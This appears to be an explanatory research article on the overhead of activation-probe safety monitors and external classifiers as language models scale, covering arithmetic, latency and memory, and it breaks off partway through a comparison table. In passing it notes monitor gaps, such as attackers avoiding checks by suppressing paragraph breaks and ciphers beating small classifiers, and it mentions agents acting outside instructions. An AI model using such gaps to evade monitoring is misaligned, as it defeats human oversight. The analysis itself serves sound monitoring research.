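# How the overhead of activation monitoring changes with model size, and what that means for safety probes on frontier models

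## What is an activation monitor, and what does "overhead" mean?

An activation monitor is a small classifier attached to a language model. It takes the numbers, called activations, that the model computes internally while processing a conversation, and raises a flag when they resemble those that accompanied dangerous text in the monitor's training examples. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have built such monitors to catch people who want help with cyberattacks or weapons, and OpenAI also runs them on AI agents that might act outside their instructions. Monitors are appealing mostly because they require little extra computation. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, call them a standard tool that adds "negligible inference cost", where inference means running a model after it has been trained. The size of this overhead, and whether it shrinks further as models grow, depends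 on what one counts.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the vector using information from earlier tokens. The resulting vectors, one per token at each layer, are the model's activations, or hidden states. The length of each vector is the hidden dimension, d. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and a hidden dimension of 8,192, so it produces 80 vectors of 8,192 numbers each for every token.

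The layers revise the activations by multiplying them by parameters, a far larger set of numbers learned in training and then fixed. The "70B" in the model's name means it has about 70 billion parameters. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The amount of arithmetic it takes is nearly proportional to the parameter count, because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token.

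Inference has two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model reads the prompt, processing many of its tokens together. This phase largely determines the time to first token, which is the wait before any output appears. During decode, the model generates one token at a time, running a forward pass for each and feeding each new token back in as input. The wait between output tokens is the inter-token latency. In prefill, a chip can fetch a parameter from memory once and apply it to many tokens, so arithmetic tends to be the limit. In decode, it has to fetch gigabytes of parameters and stored conversation data at every step, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle. A monitor that checks prompts runs during prefill, while one that checks replies has to keep up with decode.

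### How a probe scores a text

The classifier inside an activation monitor is a probe, and the simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each of the d numbers in a token's activation by a weight, adds up the products (a dot product), adds a constant called the bias, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With x for the activation, w for the weights and b for the bias, the score of one token is

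p = σ(w · x + b)

Suppose d is 4, with activation (0.5, −1.2, 2.0, 0.3), weights (1.0, 0.5, 0.8, −1.0) and bias −0.5. The products are 0.5, −0.6, 1.6 and −0.3, which sum to 1.2. Adding the bias gives 0.7, and σ(0.7) is about 0.67. To find w and b, developers run texts labelled harmful or harmless through the model, save the activations, and adjust w and b until the harmful texts score high and the harmless ones score low.

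A real linear probe is barely more complicated. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes one for Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with d = 5,376. It has 5,377 parameters, one weight for each number in the vector and one bias. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use the same formula but also try joining the activations of several layers into one long vector. An all-layer probe joins the activations of every layer. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Wu and Wei count 3,584 weights in their single-layer probe and 100,352 in their all-layer probe, 28 times as many.

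That gives one score per token, but the developer wants one verdict per text. Pooling is the rule for turning the token scores into that verdict. For example, a text of four tokens might have raw scores, before the sigmoid, of −2, −2, 4 and −2.

| Pooling rule | Pooled score | After the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | −2 | 0.12 |
| Mean of all tokens | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.25 | 0.78 |
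| Maximum over tokens | 4 | 0.98 |

The moving average here starts at zero and gives half its weight to the newest token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses the same setting. If the alarm threshold is 0.5, the first two rules let this text through and the other two flag it.

Whether the mean or the maximum is right depends on what the third token was. If it belonged to a real attack request surrounded by harmless padding, the mean hides it. Kramár and colleagues, who work on cyberattack prompts sent to Google's Gemini, designed a probe around the maximum because a harmful passage can be a tiny part of a very long prompt. If the token was just a misleading word, the maximum produces a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues average scores over a window of consecutive tokens so that one unusual activation can't get a whole reply flagged.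 For some questions, the evidence is spread throughout the text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried to identify conversations in which a lot was at stake for someone. Probes that took every token into account did best, and the last-token probe did consistently badly.

Pooling requires very little arithmetic, but it affects when the monitor's verdict is available. A moving average gives a new verdict after every generated token, early enough to stop a reply partway through.

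More elaborate probes include attention probes and MLP (multilayer perceptron) probes. An attention probe learns two sets of weights, one to score each token and one to set how much that token counts in the average. A single word can still cause an error. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but no longer did so once they deleted "emergency". An MLP probe puts a small neural network before the final score, so it can detect patterns that a weighted sum would miss.

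A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents an activation using a few features from a dictionary much larger than the activation itself. A linear probe can then take those features as input. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) used a dictionary of about 512,000 features, with about 64 active per token, on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. For a model with d = 8,192, computing the entire dictionary would take roughly 4 billion multiplications per token, while a linear probe alone takes 8,192. Tillman and Mossing found that about 1,000 well-chosen features were enough, and they changed the autoencoder so that each feature could be computed independently. Computing only the chosen features would take about 8 million multiplications per token.

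As Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a probe with a pooling rule also needs a threshold before an operator can deploy it as a monitor. Crossing that threshold has to stop the task, send it to a check that uses more compute, or call in a person.

### The alternative: a second model that reads the text

The more familiar way to monitor a language model is with an external classifier, a second language model that reads the conversation and judges whether the content is harmful. The classifier processes the text from scratch, using its own parameters and forward passes. Kramár and colleagues note that this can double the total cost if the second model is about as capable as the first. Developers usually choose a smaller model, but the added compute is still noticeable. An earlier Anthropic system of this type added 23% to compute, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

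A probe doesn't need to read the text a second time, because the monitored model already computed the activations while answering. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that running Llama-3.3-70B as a classifier takes about 140 billion operations per token, while a mean-pooling probe on the same model's activations takes 8,192. They acknowledge that this comparison assumes obtaining the activations adds no overhead. That is nearly true in a research script, but a production system has to move the activations from the running model to the probe, a step known as extraction.

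Some probing methods still require extra forward passes. Tillman and Mossing also tested "prompted probing", which places the text inside a question, such as whether it contains violence, runs the model on the result, and probes the resulting activations. The method worked well with few training examples, but the extra passes bring its compute use closer to that of an external classifier.

There is little evidence so far that activations reveal things about the model that the text does not. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors trained on the internal states of the run that produced a behaviour with monitors trained on a replay of the same exchange with altered wording or formatting. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (1 is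 perfect, 0.5 is guessing). Monitors trained on the original states consistently scored higher, but by no more than 0.014 over the best replay. The monitors were larger than linear probes and covered only two kinds of behaviour, so the result isn't conclusive, but it suggests that replaying the exchange could recover most of the signal, and that the strongest argument for using the original activations is that the model has already computed them. One drawback of activation monitors, noted in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), is that each is tied to one version of one model, whereas a classifier that works from text can be reused with the next.

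### Four ways to count the overhead

Fractional overhead is the extra resource a monitor uses, divided by what the model uses without it:

overhead = (cost with monitor − cost without monitor) / cost without monitor

The 23% above is a fractional overhead in compute, the number of arithmetic operations. One can also measure overhead as added latency (time to first token or inter-token latency), as the memory the monitor occupies on the chip, or as lost throughput, the drop in total tokens per second that the same hardware delivers to all its users.

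These quantities do not always change together, even without a monitor. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, timed a small model on one Nvidia B300, a current data-centre chip. With one user, it produced 445 tokens per second. With sixteen users sharing the chip, it produced 2,346 in total, but each user's wait per token rose from 2.15 to 6.35 milliseconds. The arithmetic per token was the same in both cases. They also attribute more than a millisecond of the time per token to layers of software, however small the model is. The two work for a start-up selling a rival chip, so they have an incentive to make Nvidia's look wasteful, but the trade-off between total output and each user's wait is familiar.

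This example uses invented numbers. Without a monitor, a model needs 100 billion operations and 20 milliseconds per token. The model and 20 users' conversations, at 2 GB each, fill the machine's 180 GB of memory. The monitor is a linear probe that needs 10,000 operations per token, so its compute overhead is one part in ten million. But the serving software pauses for 1 millisecond after each token to copy the activations out and wait for the score, a latency overhead of 5%. The monitor also reserves 4 GB for the copied activations, a memory overhead of about 2%, which leaves room for two fewer conversations. The machine now serves 18 users at 21 milliseconds per token instead of 20 users at 20 milliseconds, so total output falls from 1,000 tokens per second to about 857, a loss of 14%.

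So the probe adds almost no operations, but its operator needs about 17% more machines to serve the same traffic. Better engineering could remove most of the need for extra machines without changing the operation count, for example by scoring one token while the model processes the next. A claim of negligible overhead therefore means little without a unit of measurement.

The ratio leaves out some kinds of overhead. Gao lists latency and memory, along with the effort of reviewing alarms and the loss when a monitor interrupts legitimate work. The last two don't depend directly on how many operations the probe performs.

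A larger model takes more resources both to run and to monitor. It has more parameters and does more work per token. Its activation vectors are also longer, so a linear probe has more weights and the software has more data to copy, and an all-layer probe has more layers to cover. The overhead falls only if the resources needed to run the model grow faster than those needed to monitor it, and the result may differ depending on the unit of measurement. For example, a fixed software delay becomes a smaller share of the total time only if the larger model is slower per token, and developers counteract that slowdown by spreading big models over more chips.

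The question matters most for the largest models. They can do the most damage in the wrong hands, which is a reason to monitor all of their traffic instead of a sample, and a comparably capable external classifier is most expensive to run for them. OpenAI has described a monitoring system that runs activation classifiers on every token its models generate, backed by more expensive automated investigators. For its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has also extended misalignment monitoring to all external use that involves tools, and said that this came "with significant compute cost". That cost is for the whole system, including the investigators, and OpenAI did not say how much of it comes from the probes.

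## How should a monitor's share of compute change as the model grows?

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation vector, while the model's layers are mostly matrices, which have one weight for each pair of input and output numbers. If the activation vector doubles in length, the probe doubles in size and the matrices quadruple, so the probe's share of the compute halves. More elaborate monitors contain matrices of their own, and their share can fall slowly, stay flat or rise.

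A language model's vectors contain far fewer weights than its matrices. In *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied scale vectors, which language models use to rescale their activations. Each has d weights, as many as a linear probe on one layer. In a model with 1,028,065,024 parameters, all the scale vectors together had 80,640, less than one ten-thousandth of the total.

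### The ratio for linear probes

A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. In the textbook design, each layer has two parts. The attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, contains four matrices of size d by d, or 4d² weights. The feed-forward part processes each token separately. One of its matrices expands the vector from d numbers to 4d and another shrinks it back, which takes 8d² weights. With L layers, the parameter count is

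P ≈ 12Ld²

At two operations per parameter, the model needs about 2P operations per token. A linear probe on one layer needs d multiplications and d additions, or 2d operations. Its share of the model's compute is

2d / 2P = d / 12Ld² = 1 / (12Ld)

An all-layer linear probe does this at every layer, so it needs 2Ld operations:

2Ld / 2P = Ld / 12Ld² = 1 / (12d)

For a model with 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096, the one-layer probe adds one operation for every 1.6 million that the model performs, and the all-layer probe adds one for every 49,000. Doubling the number of layers would halve the one-layer probe's share of compute but leave the all-layer probe's share unchanged, because the all-layer probe's compute would double along with the model's.

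Even the all-layer probe does less arithmetic than the model's own normalisation. Twice per layer, a typical model divides the activation by its overall magnitude and multiplies it by a scale vector. This takes about 4d operations each time, or 8d per layer, compared with the probe's 2d. The all-layer probe that Wu and Wei used also rescales each layer's activation before scoring it, which roughly doubles its operation count but still leaves it below that of normalisation.

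### Monitors with matrices of their own

An MLP probe with m hidden units multiplies the activation by a d by m matrix, so it needs about 2dm operations and its share of compute is m/(12Ld). If m stays fixed as models grow, the share falls at the same rate as a one-layer linear probe's but remains m times larger. If the developer widens the probe along with the model, so that m = cd with c constant, the share becomes c/(12L), which doesn't depend on the model's width.

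The encoder of a sparse autoencoder, which turns an activation into features, behaves the same way. If its dictionary has k times as many features as the activation has numbers, its share of compute is k/(12L). Tillman and Mossing used a dictionary of about 512,000 features, which would be roughly 62 times the length of an 8,192-number activation. Computing all of these features would add about 6.5% to the compute of a dense model with 80 layers. Computing only about 1,000 chosen features, as they did, makes the encoder a probe of fixed width and would reduce the share to about 0.013%.

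Developers can also copy one of the model's layers, retrain the copy as a classifier, and run it on the activations that enter the original. The copy adds one layer's parameters, 12d², so its share is 1/L. An external classifier with Q parameters needs 2Q operations per token, so its share is Q/P.

Some probes can't be scaled up in their plain form. *Beyond Linear Probes* adds products of activations to the linear score so that the probe can respond to combinations. Scoring every pair takes d² weights, and scoring every triplet takes d³. With d = 8,192, the triplets alone would need 550 billion weights, several times as many as a 72-billion-parameter model has. The paper avoids this by building each set of products from a limited number of vectors of length d. The probe's weight count and compute then grow with d as they do for an MLP probe of fixed width.

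The table gives each design's share of compute and the exponent with which that share scales with parameter count. With an exponent of −1, a model with ten times as many parameters has one tenth the share. For the same increase in parameters, the share falls by a factor of 4.6 with an exponent of −2/3, 3.2 with −1/2 and 2.2 with −1/3. The last column assumes that depth increases in proportion to width, so that P grows as d³.

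| Monitor | Share of compute | Only width grows | Only depth grows | Both grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 1/(12Ld) | −1/2 | −1 | −2/3 |
| Linear probe, all layers | 1/(12d) | −1/2 | 0 | −1/3 |
| MLP probe, fixed width m | m/(12Ld) | −1/2 | −1 | −2/3 |
| MLP probe, width cd | c/(12L) | 0 | −1 | −1/3 |
| Sparse autoencoder encoder, kd features | k/(12L) | 0 | −1 | −1/3 |
| Probe scoring every triplet | d/(12L) | +1/2 | −1 | 0 |
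| One retrained layer | 1/L | 0 | −1 | −1/3 |
| External classifier, fixed size Q | Q/P | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| External classifier, fixed fraction q of the model | q | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As a model grows, the share of compute used by an external classifier doesn't fall if developers enlarge the classifier in step with the model. Nor does the share used by a matrix-based monitor that they install at every layer. Encoders on every layer use k/12 as much compute as the model, so with k = 16 they would need more than the model itself.

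The evidence on whether probes need to be wide is mixed. Wu and Wei replaced their one-layer linear probe for telling true statements from false ones with MLP probes of 16, 64 and 256 hidden units on 13 models. With a million training examples, the widest lowered AUROC by 0.001 on average. On a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to slip past safeguards, *Beyond Linear Probes* found gains of up to 10% in accuracy over linear probes, though only for some models and some categories of harm. Those gains came from the compact version of the polynomial, so neither result gives a developer a reason to let the probe's compute grow with d².

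The compute for a nonlinear probe also depends on how often it runs. The polynomial probe averages the activations over the whole prompt and classifies the average, so it computes the products once per prompt instead of once per token. It can also stop after the linear term if the score is already clearly high or low. With this early exit, it performed about as well as the full polynomial while using, on average, only slightly more parameters per prompt than a linear probe. Averaging saves less compute if the monitor must run the classifier again after every generated token.

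### Why a fixed external classifier has the steepest decline

In the table, overhead falls fastest for the external classifier of fixed size, which probes are meant to replace. A classifier with 4 billion parameters adds 40% to the compute of a dense model with 10 billion, 4% to one with 100 billion, and 0.4% to one with a trillion. The advantage of probes is therefore that their overhead starts thousands or millions of times lower, not that it falls as the model grows.

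The linear probe's compute advantage over the classifier narrows as models grow, because the probe gets longer while the classifier stays the same size. A 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 4.5 million times as much compute as a linear probe when d is 896, and about 490,000 times as much when d is 8,192. This narrowing would matter only for extremely large models.

More seriously, a fixed classifier may stop being good enough. A stronger model can follow requests in ciphers, obscure languages or specialist jargon that a small classifier can't decode, and an attacker can exploit the difference. If developers respond by enlarging the classifier, the last row of the table applies instead of the second-last, and the classifier's share of compute no longer declines. A probe avoids this problem because it uses the large model's own internal representations of the text.

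### From half a billion to 72 billion parameters

Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, shows how closely real models follow these formulas. Wu and Wei probed all seven sizes, which range from about 0.5 billion parameters, with 24 layers and a hidden dimension of 896, to about 72 billion parameters, with 80 layers and a hidden dimension of 8,192. The next table divides the number of weights in each monitor by these parameter counts, except for the retrained layer, where it uses 1/L.

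| Monitor | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-72B | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 0.00018% | 0.000011% | 16-fold |
| Linear probe, all layers | 0.0043% | 0.0009% | 5-fold |
| MLP probe, 256 hidden units | 0.046% | 0.0029% | 16-fold |
| Encoder with 16d features | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.7-fold |
| One retrained layer | 4.2% | 1.25% | 3.3-fold |
| External classifier, 4 billion parameters | 800% | 5.6% | 144-fold |

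Every probe in the table gets bigger in absolute terms, but the model grows faster. The all-layer probe grows from 21,504 weights to 655,360, a factor of about 30, while the model grows by a factor of 144.

The formulas predict a steeper decline than this. The one-layer share should fall about 30-fold under 1/(12Ld), and the all-layer share should fall ninefold under 1/(12d). Both formulas assume that the model has 12Ld² parameters, but the actual multiple of Ld² is about 13 for the 72B model and about 26 for the 0.5B model. More than a quarter of the small model's parameters are in the table that converts its vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens into vectors, and its feed-forward matrices are also wide for its size. The probe's share of the small model is therefore smaller than the formulas predict, which makes the decline shallower. The measured exponents are about −0.55 for the one-layer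 probe and −0.31 for the all-layer probe, compared with −2/3 and −1/3 in the idealised case.

Real model families don't grow smoothly either. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-7B wider than Qwen2.5-3B but gave it fewer layers, 28 instead of 36. One retrained layer's share therefore rises from 2.8% in the 3B model to 3.6% in the 7B. A developer who extrapolated from the 1.5B and 3B models, which have 28 and 36 layers, would have expected it to fall.

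The 16-fold decline is the most impressive number for probes, and it has almost no practical value. Nobody's budget depends on whether a monitor adds two millionths of the model's compute or a tenth of a millionth. A decline would be worth something for monitors that cost several percent, and those either improve slowly with size or improve only if their designers hold them fixed. (These are operation counts, not measured latencies.)

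### A published count for a 32-billion-parameter model

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) provide a check on the derivation in *When Do Model Internals Help?*. They attached four kinds of probe to the 48th layer of Qwen2.5-32B, where d is 5,120, and compared them with two external classifiers. One was a Qwen2.5-7B model they fine-tuned for the task, and the other was Qwen3Guard, a ready-made safety classifier with 4 billion parameters.

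Guan and colleagues estimated the operations that each monitor adds to an average exchange. In the table, T is the number of tokens, about 442 for the probes and slightly different for the classifiers. They left out the model's own compute, which is about 28 trillion operations for 442 tokens by the 2P rule. The last column divides each monitor's added operations by that figure.

| Monitor | Operations for T tokens | Per exchange | Share of the model's compute |
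|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | 2d | 10,200 | 0.00000004% |
| Mean probe | Td + 2d | 2.27 million | 0.000008% |
| Rolling probe | 2Td + 2T | 4.53 million | 0.000016% |
| Attention probe | 4Td + 5T | 9.05 million | 0.00003% |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 2QT | 3.42 trillion | 12% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 2QT | 6.99 trillion | 25% |

The rolling probe scores every token, averages the scores over windows of 16 tokens, and takes the highest average. It is the closest match to the one-layer linear probe in the derivation, and its share of compute is what d/P predicts. The other probes differ from it by small factors, except for the last-token probe, which computes only one dot product per exchange. Pooling rules can change the operation count by a factor of several hundred without changing how it scales with d.

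Qwen3Guard needs about 760,000 times as many operations as the rolling probe for a modest improvement in detection. On complete exchanges, its AUROC was 0.996, compared with 0.982 for the best probe, which averages activations. When the monitors had to score replies as they unfolded, Qwen3Guard caught 95% of the harmful ones and flagged 5.8% of the safe ones, while the rolling probe caught 91% and flagged 1.7%. The test used only two kinds of jailbreak, neither adapted to the monitors, so the ranking might change against a determined attacker.

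The comparison also assumes that the probe can read activations from the run that produced the reply. In other experiments, Guan and colleagues passed exchanges from smaller models through Qwen2.5-32B just to obtain activations for the probe. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this extra pass takes about 21 times as much compute as producing the original reply. They point out that the probe then saves no compute compared with an external classifier.

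Replaying a text through the same model adds 100% to compute at every model size. In Wu and Wei's tests on Qwen2.5, the best single layer for a linear probe was between 64% and 80% of the way through the model at every size. Stopping the replay at that layer would still add roughly two thirds to four fifths of a forward pass, and this overhead wouldn't fall in larger models.

### Mixture-of-experts models

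Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design instead of a dense one. Each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have a very large total parameter count but use only a small number of parameters, called active parameters, for each token. Compute depends on the active parameters, so they are the right denominator for a monitor's share.

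Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released in 2026, has 34.7 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. Using the total instead of the active count would understate any monitor's share of compute by a factor of nearly 12. This error is harmless for a linear probe. With a hidden dimension of 2,048, a one-layer probe's share would be about 0.00007% using active parameters and 0.000006% using the total.

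For an external classifier guarding a mixture-of-experts model, the overhead depends heavily on whether one counts the model's total or active parameters. A dense classifier with 4 billion parameters has an overhead of 12% relative to total parameters but about 133% relative to active parameters, so it needs more compute per token than the model it guards. Mixture-of-experts designs therefore strengthen the case for probes by raising the relative overhead of external classifiers, even though the probes themselves don't need any less compute.

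In mixture-of-experts models, a monitor's share of compute also need not change with the total parameter count. Suppose a developer goes from 35 billion to 350 billion parameters only by adding experts, and keeps the layers, the hidden dimension and the number of experts per token the same. The compute per token barely changes, so the overhead of any monitor of fixed design barely changes either. The exponents in the first table hold only for active parameters, so we can't infer much about two frontier models' monitoring overhead by comparing their total sizes.

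For detection, a mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count seems to matter more than its active count. Wu and Wei measured a probe error (1 minus AUROC) of 0.044 on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. From the trend among dense models of the same family, they would have expected 0.028 at its total of 34.7 billion parameters and 0.089 at its active count of 3 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the dense model size that matches the measured error is closer to the total than to the active count. A Gemma model gave a similar result. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, a probe on a mixture-of-experts model gets much of the benefit of the total parameter count while its share of compute depends on the active count.

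### Quantised models and long contexts

Quantisation stores a model's parameters in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. The model still performs the same number of multiplications, so the shares above don't change when measured in operations. But if the monitor stays at 16 bits, its share of time or data can rise up to fourfold, because chips can perform the model's low-precision arithmetic faster and fetch a quarter as many bytes of its parameters during decode. For one retrained layer in an 80-layer model, that would mean up to 5% instead of 1.25%.

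Developers can quantise the monitor too, and the factor of four is a constant, so it doesn't change the exponents. But the trend does change if developers quantise large models more aggressively than small ones, which is tempting because large models are expensive to serve. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B runs at 4 bits, while Qwen2.5-0.5B and both probes stay at 16. Measured in bytes, the one-layer probe's share then falls fourfold instead of 16-fold between the smaller model and the larger one, and the all-layer probe's fivefold decline almost disappears, though both shares remain tiny. Developers would also have to check that the probe still works, since quantisation slightly alters the activations it was trained on.

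Long contexts, by contrast, lower a linear probe's share of compute. The 2P estimate leaves out the work of comparing each new token with the T tokens before it, which takes about 4LTd operations. In the textbook model, this equals the 2P operations when T reaches 6d, or about 5,400 tokens for a hidden dimension of 896 and 49,000 for 8,192. For Qwen2.5-72B, a context of 100,000 tokens would add about 262 billion operations per token to the usual 144 billion. The probe still needs 2d operations per token, so its share falls by almost two thirds.

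At extreme lengths, comparing tokens takes up most of the model's compute, and the formulas change. The one-layer probe's share approaches 1/(2LT), and the all-layer probe's approaches 1/(2T), which doesn't depend on model size. At 100,000 tokens, the all-layer probe's share is only 0.0005%, so it doesn't matter that it no longer shrinks as the model grows.

An external classifier also has to read the long context, which increases a small classifier's compute proportionally more than a large model's. The compute for comparing tokens grows with the number of layers times the hidden width (L × d), which differs less between small and large models than the parameter count does. Qwen2.5-7B has about a tenth of the parameters of Qwen2.5-72B, so using it as a classifier for the larger model would add about 10% to compute on short texts. Its L × d is 100,352, compared with 655,360 for the larger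 model, so on very long texts the overhead would climb towards 15%. Newer designs such as Kimi-Linear replace some of this token-by-token comparison with operations that take less compute, so long contexts have a weaker effect on both the classifier and the monitored model when they use such designs.

### Models with unpublished dimensions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the hidden dimension (d), number of layers or active parameter count of their flagship models, so outsiders can't calculate a monitor's exact share of compute. They can still show that a linear probe's share is very small. In ordinary transformer designs, dense or mixture-of-experts, each layer applies more than d² weights to every token. A linear probe that reads every layer has only d weights per layer, so its share must be below 1/d. Even with a hidden dimension of 2,000, which would be small for a frontier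 model, that limit is 0.05%, and a probe on a single layer uses far less.

For every other design, the monitor's share of compute depends on the missing numbers. One retrained layer adds about 1.7% to compute in a model with 60 layers and 0.8% in one with 120. A classifier with 10 billion parameters adds 5% in a model that uses 200 billion parameters per token and 50% in one that uses 20 billion. Both sizes are plausible for a large mixture-of-experts model, and someone outside the company can't tell which applies.

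## What latency has been measured on models of different sizes?

Measured delays are much larger than operation counts suggest. A linear probe that adds a millionth to a model's arithmetic can add more than 10% to the time of a single step, because collecting the activations and starting the calculation also take time. In published timings on models from 1.5 billion to 124 billion parameters, the overhead ranges from under 0.5% to 52%. The effect of model size is hard to isolate because the studies differ in how often the probe runs, how efficiently it is written, and what baseline time they use to calculate the percentage.

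### The time for one probe call

*Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses a linear classifier to detect when a reasoning model has got stuck repeating itself. The classifier reads the final layer's activation at each paragraph break. It does the same computation as a one-layer linear probe, though it isn't a safety monitor. Xie and colleagues timed one call to the classifier and one forward pass of the model, averaged over five runs, on three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used four Nvidia A100 chips to generate text but don't say whether they ran the timings on the same machine. The last two columns show the classifier's time divided by the model's.

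| Model | Hidden dimension | Model, one token | Classifier, one call | Overhead, scoring every token | Overhead, scoring every 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 1,536 | 31.52 ms | 4.96 ms | 15.7% | 0.49% |
| Qwen-7B | 3,584 | 39.16 ms | 4.95 ms | 12.6% | 0.40% |
| Llama-8B | 4,096 | 41.12 ms | 4.95 ms | 12.0% | 0.38% |

The classifier takes about 5 milliseconds whether the activation has 1,536 numbers or 4,096. A data-centre chip can perform more than 100 trillion operations per second, so the arithmetic should take less than a billionth of a second. Nearly all of the 5 milliseconds must be fixed overhead, the time software needs to prepare the calculation, send it to the chip and collect the result.

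If the probe's launch time is fixed, the overhead depends only on how long the model takes per token. The 8B model takes only 30% longer per token than the 1.5B model, despite having more than five times as many parameters. The overhead therefore falls by about a quarter, whereas a linear probe's share of operations would fall by half. If time per token grew in proportion to model size, a model ten times as large would have a tenth of the overhead, which is a steeper fall than in the probe's share of operations.

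Software overhead also seems to account for most of the models' own times. An A100 reads about 2 terabytes per second from memory, so it could fetch the 8B model's 16 gigabytes of parameters in about 8 milliseconds, a fifth of the measured time. If a developer brought the model close to that speed without changing the classifier, scoring every token would add about 60% to the model's time. Making the model faster raises the monitor's percentage overhead unless the developer makes the monitor faster too.

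Other measurements show that a probe can take less than 5 milliseconds. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear probe to predict whether a model needs an outside tool, such as a calculator or a search engine, to answer a question. The probe reads the activations of the prompt's last token at every layer. The added time below covers collecting those activations and computing the score. Sun and colleagues don't name a chip alongside these figures. Their layer counts include one extra for the vectors that enter the first layer.

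| Model | Layers read | Hidden dimension | Numbers read by the probe | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29 | 2,048 | 59,392 | 0.38 ms |
| Qwen3-4B | 37 | 2,560 | 94,720 | 0.38 ms |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33 | 4,096 | 135,168 | 0.35 ms |
| Qwen3-14B | 41 | 5,120 | 209,920 | 0.40 ms |
| Qwen3-32B | 65 | 5,120 | 332,800 | 0.57 ms |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81 | 8,192 | 663,552 | 0.69 ms |

The smallest of these probes reads 14 times as many numbers as Xie and colleagues' largest classifier but takes about a thirteenth of the time. The software implementation evidently affects latency far more than the number of weights in the probe.

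From the 1.7B model to the 70B model, the probe's input grows 11-fold but its time grows only 1.8-fold. The time seems to rise with the number of layers. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B have the same hidden dimension, but the 32B model has 24 more layers and its probe takes 0.17 milliseconds longer. A formula of 0.12 milliseconds plus 0.007 per layer matches the measured times for the five larger models to within 0.01 milliseconds. This is probably because the software collects one vector from each layer in turn, which takes a few microseconds per layer regardless of the vector's length. Six data points are too few to prove this, but if it's right, reading a single layer would avoid most of the delay. On the 70B model, reading only the middle layer would lower the probe's AUROC from 0.936 to 0.912.

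### How often the probe runs, and what its time is divided by

Sun and colleagues describe their probes' overhead as less than 1% of a typical prefill time of 10 to 100 milliseconds, but this holds for all six models only when prefill takes more than 69 milliseconds. The probe on the 70B model adds 0.69% to a 100-millisecond prefill and would add 6.9% to a 10-millisecond one. Even the fastest of the six probes would add 3.5% to a 10-millisecond prefill.

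The prefill range is a general figure, not a measurement of each model, so these results can't show whether the overhead falls as models get larger. If prefill takes 10 milliseconds on the 1.7B model and 100 milliseconds on the 70B model, the overhead falls from 3.8% to 0.69%. If the developer spreads the 70B model over enough chips that prefill takes 50 milliseconds on both models, the overhead rises from 0.76% to 1.4%.

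This probe runs once per prompt, so its delay is a much smaller share of the time for a complete reply. A monitor that checks every generated token adds that delay each time. Sun and colleagues put typical generation time at 5 to 50 milliseconds per token, so running the 70B model's probe at every token would increase generation time by 1.4% to 14%.

Xie and colleagues keep overhead low by calling the classifier only at paragraph breaks. On maths problems, the models wrote a break about every 32 tokens, so one 5-millisecond call is spread over 32 forward passes. For the 7B model, the overhead is 4.95 ms / (32 × 39.16 ms), or about 0.4%. They describe this as a theoretical estimate, not a measurement of complete replies. They also propose running the classifier while the model computes its next token. This should add almost no delay because the classifier finishes first, but its result would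 arrive one token late.

If a safety monitor scores only once per paragraph, a harmful passage could reach the user before the next check unless the server holds the text back, and an attacker could avoid checks by asking for a reply without paragraph breaks. Scoring at fixed intervals, such as every 32 tokens, would save as much time without relying on paragraph breaks. The repetition detector and the tool predictor can make up for the delay they add by shortening replies or avoiding tool calls, but a safety monitor saves no time this way on harmless traffic.

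### Probes and separate guard models

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, compared probes with external classifiers, which they call guard models. They ran Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of toxicity-labelled messages to chatbots. The model handled one prompt at a time and generated a single token for each. The baseline was the same model without a probe or guard model. They do not name the GPU.

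All three probes read every token at every layer. Each combines the tokens within a layer into one vector, then combines the layers' vectors into one for the final classifier. The pooling probe takes averages or maximums. The scoring probe learns how much weight to give each token and layer. The attention probe runs a small attention block at every layer. Each guard model runs before the 3B model starts.

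| Check | Weights added | Time per prompt | Overhead | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.43 ms | – | 6.5 GB |
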